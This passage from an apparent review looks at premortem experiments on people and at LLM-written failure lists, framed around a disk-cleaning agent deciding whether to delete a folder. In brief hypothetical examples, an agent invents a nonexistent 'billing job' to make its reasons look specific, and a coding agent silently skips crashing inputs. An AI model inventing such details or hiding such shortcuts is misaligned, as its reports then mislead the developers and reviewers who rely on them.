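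Weick's explanation might still apply to models in a different form. A model can't recall having done something similar, but its training text includes many accounts by people who have. People often describe a past failure in an incident report that names the job, the folder and the hour, while they often list possible failures in a checklist. A prompt in the past tense may therefore lead a model to write something more like an incident report. This is a guess about training text, and none of the experiments above tests it.

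Even if the guess is right, the added detail might be invented. "The 2 a.m. billing job found its folder empty" sounds specific even if there is no billing job. Kane and colleagues' judges would rightly have called this story less typical than "there was no backup". But if the job doesn't exist, the story is worse than the remark about backups, because the agent has to spend time finding out that it is false.

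Presenting failure as certain could affect a model's answer even if the model has no memory. When asked what might go wrong, a model can answer "nothing much". If it is told to assume failure and follows instructions, it will keep going until it has explained the failure, and may write more as a result. But extra reasons are much less useful from a model than from a person, because a developer who wants thirteen reasons instead of ten can ask for thirteen.

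A useful test on models would therefore fix the number of reasons, run all four prompts from the table on the same actions, and count how many reasons in each list match something in the agent's context or on the server. It should include safe actions, since the two prompts on the right present those as failures too. Certainty had the stronger effect on people, but if the bottom-left prompt produced as many true causes as the premortem, a developer could use it without falsely telling the agent that its action had ended in disaster.

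## Experiments on premortems for plans: confidence, risks named and results

People run a premortem while they can still change the plan, so the obvious test is to see how the plan turns out. Few researchers have done that. Most have asked people how confident they are in a plan before and after the exercise, which is quick and doesn't require knowing whether the plan would have worked.

### A flu plan and a password change

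In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, lists the study's five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique and a control. According to Collins, the premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had already failed, lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

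The students who listed only cons are the most useful comparison because they also thought only about faults. Their confidence fell about half as far as the premortem group's, so a premortem seems to have an effect beyond that of ordinary fault-finding. Veinott and colleagues attribute this to both the certainty of the failure and the focus on reasons for it, which fits the 1989 finding that certainty matters more than looking back. Participants could also have reported lower confidence because they guessed that the experimenter expected it after telling them the plan had failed.

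Confidence also recovered when the students went on to write solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. That makes sense if somebody is going to carry out the solutions. But an agent could lose and regain confidence in the same way within a few lines of text. It could imagine that the nightly job had failed, write "first confirm that nothing reads from old_exports", and then delete the folder without checking.

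In their poster *Premortem: Evaluating two structured analytic techniques for group brainstorming*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) used a more everyday plan. Students imagined that their university had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their password or lose network access. In the first experiment, 53 students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed. Each student then explained why it had completely failed, explained why it had completely succeeded, or did an unrelated filler task, before rating their confidence again.

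The premortem lowered confidence more than the other two tasks did (F(2, 51) = 4.02, p = 0.024). The effect was about four fifths of a standard deviation (d = 0.81), which researchers usually call large, but each group had only about 18 students. If d compares two groups of that size, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to very large.

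Students who imagined success did not differ reliably in confidence from those who did the filler task. An assumed success is as certain as an assumed failure, so certainty alone doesn't lower confidence; the assumed outcome has to be a failure. This fits the older experiments on explanation, in which explaining an outcome made it seem more likely. The students who imagined failure may therefore have lost confidence without noticing anything wrong with the plan.

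In the second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with a group, and confidence did not differ reliably between the two conditions (p = 0.772). The poster gives an F value of 0.85, which doesn't match that p value. An F of 0.085 would match, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The result is mildly encouraging for an agent, which has no group to talk to. But with about 21 people per condition, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a difference of nearly a full standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for groups.

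### When lower confidence is an improvement

Lower confidence is better only if confidence was too high. Suppose a plan has a probability p of succeeding and somebody puts the probability at q. A standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between q and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better, and on average it comes to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

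The first term is the same whatever the person says. The second is the person's error, and lowering q by s reduces it only if s is less than 2(q − p), which is twice the person's overconfidence. If the plan has a 70 percent chance of success, someone who drops from 90 to 75 percent is now off by 5 points instead of 20. Someone who drops from 70 to 55 percent was exactly right before the premortem and is now off by 15 points.

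Veinott and colleagues could measure how far confidence in the flu plan fell, but not whether it became more accurate, because nobody knows the plan's true chance of success. The password plan has the same problem, and it is unclear whether students were overconfident about changing a password within five days.

An agent's confidence needs to be right on average, but it also needs to fall further for faulty actions than for sound ones. If an agent has ten deletions to make and one would break something, a 15-point fall in confidence across all ten doesn't help it find the bad one. Neither experiment could test for this difference, because each used a single plan. The code-review experiments described earlier included both sound and faulty cases, and a prompt to look for violations made models more suspicious of both.

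Other training may reduce overconfidence faster than premortems do. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. This shows more than a fall in confidence would, because overconfidence is the gap between how sure people are and how often they are right. If two minutes of training can narrow that gap, a premortem that takes up to an hour needs to have another benefit, such as identifying a risk that nobody had thought of.

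### Three ways to fail, or twelve

In the exam experiment by Sanna and Schwarz, there was something to compare the students' forecasts with. Four weeks before the exam, students predicted when they would finish studying and how much time they would spend on it. Sanna and Schwarz combined the two answers into one figure in days. Classmates questioned minutes before the exam reported what they had really done, which gave a benchmark of 0.3:

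| What students listed four weeks before the exam | Prediction, in days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
| Three ways to do poorly | 1.1 |
| Twelve ways to do poorly | 4.5 |
| Three ways to do well | 4.7 |
| Twelve ways to do well | 1.4 |

Listing three ways to fail brought students' predictions much closer to what classmates had managed, but listing twelve did not change them. Students rated the difficulty of listing twelve thoughts at 9.1 on an 11-point scale, against 4.0 for three, and those asked for twelve produced 9.9 on average. As with their confidence, the difficulty of thinking of ways to fail seems to have reassured them.

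The thoughts were generic. One example, "I may not study enough", would fit any exam. A generic reason can evidently shift a forecast, so a premortem can change people's confidence without their learning anything about the specific case.

These results are tentative. The 227 students were spread over 20 combinations of task, timing and outcome, so each average comes from about eleven people. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in the conference poster *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried and failed to reproduce the benefits of listing reasons for doing poorly. A failed replication can have many causes, but the difference between listing three reasons and twelve is too uncertain to base a prompt on.

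Prompts that demand long lists of risks are a bad idea for a model, because it can easily name twelve. If the case contains only two real risks, the model has to invent the other ten. If each takes 20 seconds to check, the agent spends four minutes on a list that could have taken 40 seconds. A prompt that sets no minimum and lets the model stop when it has nothing specific left at least makes a short list possible.

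The effect seen in people could still matter when users list the reasons for failure themselves, as in SkillForge's premortem skill. If Sanna and Schwarz are right, a model that keeps asking a tired user for more reasons could make that user more confident in the plan.

### Less confident, but no more active

The largest experiments come from researchers who suspected that premortems had a side effect. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Preregistered means that they recorded their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Their poster gives the details:

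| What people were trying to do | Participants |
|---|---|
| Predict the NBA basketball playoffs | 937 |
| Predict fantasy football results | 708 |
| Reach a personal health goal | 615 |
| Solve anagrams (the pilot) | 85 |

Every participant made a prediction or set a goal. Depending on the condition, they then imagined a bad result (a premortem), imagined a good one (a "preparade"), imagined the result without being told whether it was good or bad (a "preflection"), or did nothing. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants who imagined a result listed at least two reasons for it. Everyone then had a chance to improve their prospects, for instance by doing research or updating a prediction. They also reported their confidence.

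The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. People who imagined failing were also more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than causes within it, such as their skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, because people take the credit when they imagine succeeding.

Some of that blame may be fair. Someone whose basketball predictions go wrong has usually been unlucky, and "a star player got injured" is a better explanation than "I didn't try hard enough". But luck must also have helped when the predictions came true. The difference between the two conditions suggests a bias, although part of it could come from the people who imagined success giving themselves too much credit.

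Whether an agent controls a possible cause of failure matters less than whether it can check for that cause. The agent doesn't control the nightly job, but it can read the schedule and leave the folder alone. It also doesn't control whether the user's instructions are ambiguous, but it can ask what they mean. It can do little to check for a power cut during the deletion or to prevent one. A premortem that shifted towards causes like the power cut would produce a list that was true and plausible but didn't help the agent.

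The most important finding is that people who did a premortem took no more action to improve their results than the others did, so a premortem can lower people's confidence without changing what they do. The main studies each had several hundred people, enough that a large effect on action would probably have shown up, though a small one might not have.

The preflection might suit an agent better than the premortem. With a prompt such as "It is tomorrow morning and you deleted old_exports. What happened?", the model looks back on the action without being told that it failed, so it can truthfully answer that the disk had more space and nobody noticed the deletion. Gandhi and colleagues used the preflection as a comparison and didn't test whether it produces better reasons.

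### Managers, auditors and a torpedo

Confidence is a poor measure of whether people found the right risks. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) examined the risks themselves in *How to catch a black swan*. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team had the same task, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

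A panel of senior faculty members scored the work without knowing which technique had produced it. To count as a "quality" risk, an item had to score above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Changes to the plan had to score above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. These thresholds are a sensible way to filter out generic reasons such as "the project ran out of money", which is plausible but would presumably score poorly for creativity. They might also exclude a wild story about sabotage, which could score well for creativity but poorly for plausibility.

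The premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could check which teams had named the surprises that occurred. The premortem teams found more of these "black swans" (rare, potentially catastrophic events that are hard to predict), which people had missed in the original case. In the dissertation version of *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

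Of the experiments on people, this one comes closest to measuring a hit rate, because the panel compared the list with something that had happened. But a hit rate is a share of many actions that would fail, and a single torpedo project doesn't show how the technique would do on the next case. The experiment also included no sound plan, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Since the panel judged the work of whole teams, the relevant sample is about 20 teams, roughly ten for each technique, not 101 people.

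It's also unclear what made the premortem better. Gallop and colleagues say it overcomes "deliberate ignorance" and brings out different perspectives within a team. That explanation is social, so it doesn't apply to an agent working alone. Private writing may also matter. In Klein's procedure, people write down their reasons before anyone talks, which brainstorming groups normally don't do. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together came up with fewer unique ideas than individuals working separately. A team told to write privately about what could go wrong, without imagining that the plan had already failed, might have done just as well on the torpedo.

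Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation of Material Frauds*, studied how auditors discuss possible fraud. Dickinson reports that in their experiment with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, a premortem produced more and better risks than brainstorming. This comparison leaves open the same question about private writing, but it shows that the torpedo result wasn't limited to engineers.

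### Eight years of premortems at a nuclear site

A much larger collection of risks comes from the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear facility. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, written for the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) in 2017, covers 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. Participants identified 1,232 risks, about 32 per premortem, in sessions that averaged three hours.

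Projects at the site later did a more systematic review, going through activities such as design, construction and testing one by one. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the projects' risk registers, 313 (74 percent) came from the premortems. Because the premortems came first, the later review could add only risks they had missed, and it would surely have found some of the 313 if nobody had held a premortem. A fair comparison would require running the two methods separately on the same project.

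The premortems do not seem to have been especially good at finding serious risks. In the 19 projects that had graded their risks, 19 percent of the risks from the premortems were high or force majeure (events beyond anyone's control), and 40 percent were low. EFCOG found that the later reviews identified major, moderate and low risks in essentially the same proportions as the premortems had.

Project premortems averaged 34 risks each. If the 313 risks came from those same 19 projects, about half of the risks people wrote down never reached a register. The teams may have merged duplicates or decided that some risks weren't worth tracking. A register records what a team worries about, and EFCOG's figures don't include how many of the risks came true.

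### Cadets on a challenge course

An agent would run a premortem minutes or seconds before acting, not at the start of a project lasting years. The closest human parallel is an experiment with Army cadets at Michigan Technological University, where Veinott has her laboratory. In the full version, completed in 2017, 52 cadets worked in teams on six field exercises that required planning under time pressure. They used a premortem for half the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half.

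When teams used the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach. Planning and carrying out the exercise took no longer. *Premortem light* (2016), an earlier report on 48 of the university's officer trainees, states that the exercises were new to them and that their plans were better with the premortem.

Fouls are a more useful measure than a change in confidence, because a team either commits a foul or doesn't. The comparison was also fair, because the cadets' usual method made them stop and review the plan too. Each team used both methods, so differences in ability between teams matter less. The weakness is the small number of teams, only about nine to thirteen if each had four to six members.

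The cadets also had two advantages that an agent often lacks. First, the task was unfamiliar, so mistakes were presumably common, and a premortem is much more likely to help when they are. Second, a foul breaks a rule that the organisers could explain in advance, so asking why the attempt failed may simply have reminded the cadets of the rules just before they started. If so, even quite generic reasons could have helped. For example, "somebody will touch the rope" might help on every rope exercise.

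A reminder like that could help an agent that tends to forget instructions, such as never to delete anything from a production server without asking. But a developer could put the reminder directly in the prompt. The nightly job is a harder test, because no rule mentions it and the agent has to connect two facts thirty steps apart.

### A premortem against a worst case

The same laboratory ran two more experiments in 2017, comparing the premortem with a worst-case exercise, in which people consider the most damaging thing that could happen. For old_exports, the worst case might be that the folder held the only copy of the company's payroll records. The premortem might instead identify the nightly job, a less dramatic problem that does exist in this example.

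In one experiment, 72 people from university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The premortem and the other method produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, with no statistically significant difference. In the second experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, either individually or in groups. They gave more reasons with the premortem, and groups came up with more solutions than individuals.

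The mixed result might be related to how familiar people were with the plan. People who helped write a plan already have some idea of its weaknesses, so either question may bring them to mind. People given somebody else's plan have to work out how it would unfold, and being told that it failed might help them more. This is only one possible explanation, since the experiments also differed in other ways. An agent is somewhere in between, because it wrote the plan to delete the folder but may know very little about the server.

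In both experiments, people gave different categories of reasons depending on the method, even when the number of reasons was the same. The wording therefore changes what people think about. To judge whether that change is an improvement, we would need to know which of the risks are real, not just how many categories they fall into.

### Other exercises can improve results too

Even if a premortem works better than doing nothing, assuming failure may not be the part that helps. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview", which doesn't ask the team to assume that anything has failed. The team spends five to seven minutes discussing five questions about a coming task: what it expects, what result it wants, what could help, what could get in the way, and what it will do.

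The 119 three-person teams then had to solve a fictional murder by working through 20 puzzles. Teams that had held a preview solved 9.2 on average and the others 8.0 (d = 0.39, p = 0.037). The researchers dropped three teams from the preview condition because their notes were missing or too short. They made no equivalent check on the teams without a preview, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit. Even so, the trial was more than twice the size of the cadets' trial, and it measured results.

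One of the five questions, about what could get in the way, is very close to the forward question. Schollaert and colleagues didn't include a premortem, so assuming failure might have produced a bigger gain. Any five minutes of organised discussion might also have worked as well. A test of premortem prompts for agents would have the same problem if it compared them only with an agent that acts at once, because the premortem also gives the model more text in which to reason.

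### How much weight the trials can bear

The trials that measured something close to an agent's needs tend to be the smaller ones. The numbers below assume that researchers divided people evenly between conditions where the exact split isn't known:

| Trial | People in each condition | Compared with | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veinott and colleagues | About 36 | Lists, critique, control | Conference proceedings |
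| Keysor and colleagues, first experiment | About 18 | Imagined success, filler task | Poster |
| Gandhi and colleagues, main studies | About 205 to 310 | Imagined success, neutral outcome or nothing | Conference proceedings |
| Gallop and colleagues | About 50, in some ten teams | Brainstorming | Journal |
| Cadets' field exercises | 52, using both methods | Standard military evaluation | Master's thesis |
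| Worst-case comparisons | About 36, then 41 | Worst-case exercise | Master's thesis |

The fall in confidence is the best supported of these effects. Gandhi and colleagues also found it, in much larger samples, while looking for drawbacks. This support from other researchers matters because Klein himself helped run the 2010 experiment, and Veinott worked on that experiment, the password experiments and the 2017 thesis.

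The evidence that premortems help people name better risks is thinner but still fairly good, since Gallop's managers and Trotman's auditors both did better with a premortem than with brainstorming. However, this evidence is from teams of people and may not apply to an AI agent. The evidence that premortems improve results comes largely from the experiment with cadets, which doesn't seem to have been replicated, though it would be fairly easy to repeat.

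Studies disagree on whether a premortem changes what people do. In Gandhi's study, participants who did a premortem took no more action than the others. Dickinson describes a 2017 study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes, in which teams that used premortems took steps to improve their results. Those teams had a whole semester and could hold one another to a plan, while most of Gandhi's participants were making predictions alone and online. An AI agent about to run a command has even less time, but it doesn't get bored or procrastinate.

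Gandhi's studies and Veinott and Lehman's comparison with GPT-4 seem to be the only trials from 2022 to 2026 that test a premortem against another method. The premortem became popular even though few trials had tested it. When Dickinson searched Google for the term in March 2018, he got 278,000 results, but he covered the experiments published since Klein's article in about a page of his review.

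Researchers also use the premortem without testing it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes interviews at a health centre in which staff imagined that a new procedure for helping patients quit smoking had failed and wrote down why. Like Klein's article, it presents the 30 percent figure from 1989 as a gain in accuracy.

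## Failure lists written by language models, compared with those of people and experts

Gallop's panel could judge the managers' torpedo risks without knowing how each team had produced them. Experts can judge a language model's list the same way, and several research teams have asked them to, but the lists usually came from an exercise other than a premortem.

An exception is Veinott and Lehman (2024), who in *Adaptive Planning* compared students' evaluations of a plan with one by GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. They describe their comparison as a first step. It was a qualitative case study that looked at what the reasons for failure were about. One example is enough to show that a model can give a certain kind of reason, but the study can't show how often the model does so, since another plan might bring out a different list.

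Similarity to the students' reasons doesn't show how good GPT-4's reasons are either. A shared reason could be perceptive or merely obvious, and one that only GPT-4 gave could be something every student missed or something it made up. The students' reasons also came from many people, so a single answer from a model could omit some of them and still be better than any one student's. Telling these possibilities apart requires someone who knows the subject or a record of what went wrong.

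### Hammers, dehumidifiers and fire extinguishers

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams consulted subject experts for *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* On 4 November 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 how fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys might fail or injure someone. ChatGPT then put the failures into a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering table that scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. It also suggested remedies and wrote advice for designers, users and regulators.

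Thirteen product-safety professionals returned 24 assessments, none of them for the bath toys. They rated the work from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| What the professionals rated | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Failures: completeness | 3.38 |
| Failures: correctness | 3.25 |
| Remedies: correctness | 3.25 |
| Remedies: completeness | 3.13 |
| Advice for users | 3.13 |
| Advice for designers | 2.71 |
| Severity scores | 2.58 |
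| Advice for regulators | 2.46 |
| Likelihood scores | 2.35 |
| Detection scores | 2.30 |

ChatGPT did best at listing failures, which is the main task in a premortem. It was much worse at estimating how likely they were, a step that premortems don't include. One professional thought it had put all the hazards "at the high end of likely". An agent relying on such estimates would have had little basis for deciding which of its imagined failures mattered.

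Even the lists had serious gaps. The fire extinguisher list left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that outside inspectors check it regularly. Some remedies were outlandish, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use whiteboard markers. Others were too vague to use. One professional complained that the text on hammers would make as much sense if you "substitute the word hammer for something like steak, car or airplane".

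These ratings have no human benchmark, because Collier and colleagues didn't ask any professionals to write lists of their own. The raters also knew they were judging an AI's work, which may have made them harsher or more easily impressed.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each model listed some useful failures that the others had missed, so combining lists from several models might fill gaps that asking one model repeatedly would not. All these models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model would write. The professional's complaint about hammers still provides a test that anyone can apply to any list.

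### Simulated participants and real ones

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, collected lists from people about four AI products: a chatbot companion, a talking soft toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app for arranging assisted dying, which is so far only an idea. They used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming exercise in which participants list the immediate consequences of something, then the consequences of those, and so on for three rounds. The exercise is closer to the forward question than to a premortem because it doesn't assume failure.

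For each product, six simulated participants did the exercise, all of them GPT-4.1 mini prompted to take different attitudes to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. Eighty-four people also did it. Half had relevant expertise, and 36 of the 84 could ask an AI for suggestions. A separate group of 290 experts then rated the resulting risks without knowing where they came from.

The experts judged whether each risk was systemic, meaning that it would affect society or its institutions widely. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the risk was "present only in this specific AI use", which is close to a direct measure of how specific it was. The published comparisons with people cover three of the products:

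| | Simulated participants | People alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, specificity | 3.02 | 3.54 | 3.02 |
| Griefbot, specificity | 2.82 | 2.91 | 3.01 |
| Dying app, specificity | 2.87 | 3.54 | 2.64 |
| Toy, judged systemic | 86% | 68% | 54% |
| Griefbot, judged systemic | 78% | 52% | 66% |
| Dying app, judged systemic | 78% | 63% | 63% |

Compared with the risks that people thought of alone, more of the simulated participants' risks were systemic, and experts rated them as more severe for all three products. One passage in the paper reverses the severity result, but the detailed ratings don't support it. People working alone wrote more specific risks for the toy and the dying app, with no reliable difference for the griefbot. Experts also thought they would need to learn less before they could engage with the people's risks. The simulated participants' risks scored much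 higher on usefulness for the griefbot (4.03 against 3.16) but slightly lower for the toy.

For the toy and the dying app, people with AI help wrote less specific risks than people without it, perhaps because they adopted the AI's generic suggestions. But each condition had different people, only twelve per product, so the gap may reflect who took part. Different experts also rated the simulated and the human risks, and one group may have been stricter.

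Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven specialists at length, and their answers showed more clearly what the generated risks lacked. The specialists rejected some of these risks because they would apply to any AI product. One said of data breaches, "It's anything with AI". The specialists also added 19 risks of their own. One was that a child might tell the toy about being abused and the school or the police would never find out. That risk depends on what the toy does and who talks to it, whereas one risk that the simulated participants wrote for the same toy was "Critical thinking skills decline systemically among youth".

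Repeating the simulation didn't fill the gaps. The researchers ran it 30 times per product, and few new risks appeared after about 20 runs. The final lists contained no environmental risks, although the specialists readily thought of the electronic waste that the toys would create. This supports the earlier suspicion that ten lists from one model are likely to omit the same risks.

### Four ways to measure genericness

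Expert ratings are the simplest measure, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fröhling and colleagues' wording should give a low score to a risk shared by the griefbot and the chatbot companion, even if that risk would never arise with a calculator or a search engine. A generic reason, as defined for the disk-cleaning agent, fits almost any action of the same kind, so a reason can avoid being generic without being unique to one action.

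The complaint about hammers suggests a swap test. Take a list written for one plan, replace the plan with another, and count the reasons that still fit as well as before:

survival rate = reasons that still fit ÷ all reasons on the list

A list with a survival rate of 100 percent has nothing to do with the plan. The replacement plan should be of the same kind. If an email replaced the agent's deletion, "there was no backup" would no longer fit, so it would look specific even though it applies to nearly every deletion. The hammer list's test was much easier because a hammer and a steak have so little in common, and the list still did badly.

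Another method has the model write a fresh list for each plan and measures how much the lists overlap. If A and B are the sets of reasons on two lists, a common measure is the number of reasons they share divided by the number of different reasons on both together:

overlap = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

If a model lists ten reasons why each of two plans could fail, and six reasons appear on both lists, the lists contain 14 different reasons and their overlap is 6/14, or 43 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without the overlap between two lists the model wrote for the same plan. If those share seven reasons, their overlap is 7/13, or 54 percent, so changing the plan altered the list only slightly more than asking again did.

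All four of the lists that Fröhling and colleagues published for their AI products include strained health services, weaker social cohesion and a loss of trust. That is a lot of overlap for products as different as a soft toy and an app for arranging assisted dying. Some overlap is reasonable, because the researchers chose products that all offer some form of personal support. They also gave the model a definition of systemic consequences that mentions public health and society at large, which would steer any list toward these problems.

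Counting shared reasons requires deciding when two sentences make the same point. Fröhling and colleagues had to decide this when they removed duplicates, and they checked the results with embeddings, which represent sentences as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. They merged "Social support networks weaken" and "Traditional social support networks weaken globally", which had a similarity of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. They kept both risks in a pair with a similarity of 0.68, where one was about declining mental health and the other about declining trust in mental health services. A program that counts overlap needs a cut-off between such scores, and people should check some of its decisions.

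The last measure is whether the agent can check a reason against the case. This matters most in practice, but it doesn't identify generic reasons by itself. For example, an agent can easily check whether a backup exists, but "there was no backup" is still a generic reason.

### The swap test on old_exports

Suppose the assumed-failure prompt leads the disk-cleaning agent to give five reasons why deleting old_exports was a mistake. The swap replaces that folder with old_thumbnails, an equally old folder of preview images that no job uses. Neither folder has a backup.

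| Reason | Fits old_thumbnails as well? | Can the agent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| There was no backup. | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody still needed the files. | Yes | Only by asking |
| The command had the wrong path and deleted a second folder. | Yes | Yes |
| The nightly job found its input missing. | No | Yes |
| The 2 a.m. billing job lost its price list. | Yes | Yes, and it is false |

The survival rate is four out of five. The nightly job is the only reason that distinguishes this folder from the other.

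The billing job is invented, so the facts support it no better for old_exports than for old_thumbnails. A judge who saw only the list would probably count it as specific. The swap test therefore needs a judge who has the facts of both cases, because otherwise a model can pass by inventing details.

The result also depends on the replacement. If another scheduled job read from old_thumbnails, the reason about missing input would still apply after the swap, slightly altered, and the list would look entirely generic. A good test uses several replacements, including some that the agent could safely delete.

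The wrong path is still worth checking for. That check applies to every deletion, so a developer can make it a fixed rule, and the agent doesn't have to imagine the failure each time.

### Weak models or missing facts

A model may write a generic failure list because it is too weak to connect the facts of the case, or because the prompt leaves those facts out. A developer needs to know which, because a better model would fix only the first problem. The second requires a prompt that includes the missing facts.

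The product-risk study doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers were vague because of the model or because of the prompt. Collier and colleagues deliberately named only the type of product, so that ChatGPT would consider a wide range of failures. They chose hammers partly because of a recall of 2.2 million hammers whose heads could come off unexpectedly. A prompt that says only "hammer" contains no information about whether a particular hammer has that defect. The researchers later tried common techniques for improving prompts, and the answers remained vague, but rewording a request about hammers in general doesn't add information about a particular hammer.

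ChatGPT 3.5 was weak in some respects. When Collier and colleagues asked it how tall a 150 cm person would be when standing on a 3 cm strawberry, it answered 153 cm. The prompt gave enough information, so the error came from a lack of common sense. The professionals criticised its lists for not citing safety standards, but the prompt hadn't asked for standards, and ChatGPT could cite some of them when asked.

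Instructions can make a large difference even when a model already has the facts. In *Prototype of a Generative AI-Based Analogy Application for Human Error Case Analysis*, Fujiwara, Banno and Okada (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2 descriptions of 121 industrial accidents and tested two sets of instructions. The first was a single request to analyse the causes and propose countermeasures. The second was a structured procedure that required the model to consider ten categories of cause, such as equipment, rules and training, and banned stock explanations such as "carelessness" and "lack of attention". Six safety practitioners scored the results. The model's analyses typically covered about 40 percent of the causes that experts had identified when it was given the single request, and all of them in every case when it followed the procedure.

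A perfect score in all 121 cases is suspicious. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' expectations may have influenced the scores, and the two kinds of output must have looked very different. The coverage score also doesn't penalize wrong causes, which favors a procedure that forces the model to fill ten categories. But both conditions used the same model and accident descriptions, so a weak model or missing facts can't explain the gap. When the researchers tried just adding background material during development, the model still wrote mostly about the direct causes.

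These accidents had really happened, so the task was ordinary hindsight. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) addresses, for forecasts, the separate question of whether a model's reasons hold up when nobody yet knows the outcome.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and the same prompt for a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, in which engineers work through a plant's design looking for dangerous deviations. They then compared the models' worksheets with an expert's. Because only the model varied, the comparison can show differences between models, but not what would happen without the diagram.

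*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) comes closer to separating the explanations because it combines three models with three prompts of varying specificity. However, it covers systems-engineering documents in general, and its numerical comparison measures similarity to experts' text, which does not reliably indicate whether the content is correct. A closer reading of the best set found unsupported estimates and a tendency to overspecify. These faults are the opposite of genericness and resemble the invented billing job. A prompt that only demands more detail could make them worse.

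Other recent studies give models ample information to work from. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026), models derive possible failures from a system's architectural diagrams, and people validate the results. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 invent accidents at a nuclear plant and then analyse how the operators might err. Because the model wrote the scenarios, it had all the facts the analysis could depend on. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis, which showed substantial knowledge of the field.

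In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) describe how their team of medical physicists, engineers and software developers used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for failures that the experts' own analysis of a radiotherapy planning system had missed. This is a harder task because a model gets no credit for repeating what the experts already know, so a list of familiar generic reasons would score close to zero.

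None of these studies tests one model on the same request with and without the decisive fact. A developer could easily do this for the disk-cleaning agent by running the premortem with and without the job schedule in the context, then repeating both runs with a stronger model. If the nightly job appears only in the failure lists written with the schedule, the missing fact was the problem. If the weaker model overlooks the job even with the schedule and the stronger one doesn't, the weaker model was the problem. If both overlook it even with the schedule, the developer should try different instructions before concluding that the models are at fault.

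A model that hasn't seen the schedule might still write that "some scheduled job may use this folder". That reason would apply to almost any folder on the server, but the agent would at least know which fact to look up. In the product-risk study, ChatGPT 3.5 could not follow up on a reason like that because it had no hammer to inspect.

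## Tests of whether models can say in advance what will matter

A reason for failure can be specific and true but not affect the outcome. For example, the disk-cleaning agent might point out that old_exports belongs to a different user account from the other large folders. The agent can check this, and it isn't true of every folder, but it doesn't matter if the deletion works the same way from either account. The nightly job is decisive because without it the deletion would do no harm.

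Experts who rate a list, as the product-safety professionals did, mostly judge whether its items are plausible. To find out which items are decisive, researchers need to know what happened afterwards, or at least what the decision depended on. The few tests of this kind come mainly from forecasting, where a model estimates the probability of an event and the outcome later becomes known.

### Three ways to find a crux

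In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, David Reber and three colleagues tested whether models can predict what their own forecasts will depend on. They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's separate attempts at the same decision disagree, and whose answer could change the conclusion. Their example is a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its program. This relies on the unstated assumption that those inputs don't matter, and whether they do is a crux for the researcher who has to accept or reject the code.

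They compared three ways of finding cruxes:

- Asking in advance: a model names the cruxes before it has seen any forecast.
- Reading one attempt: a model reads a single finished forecast and lists the facts that it relies on.
- Comparing many attempts: a model reads the forecasts two at a time and lists the factual questions on which each pair takes different sides.

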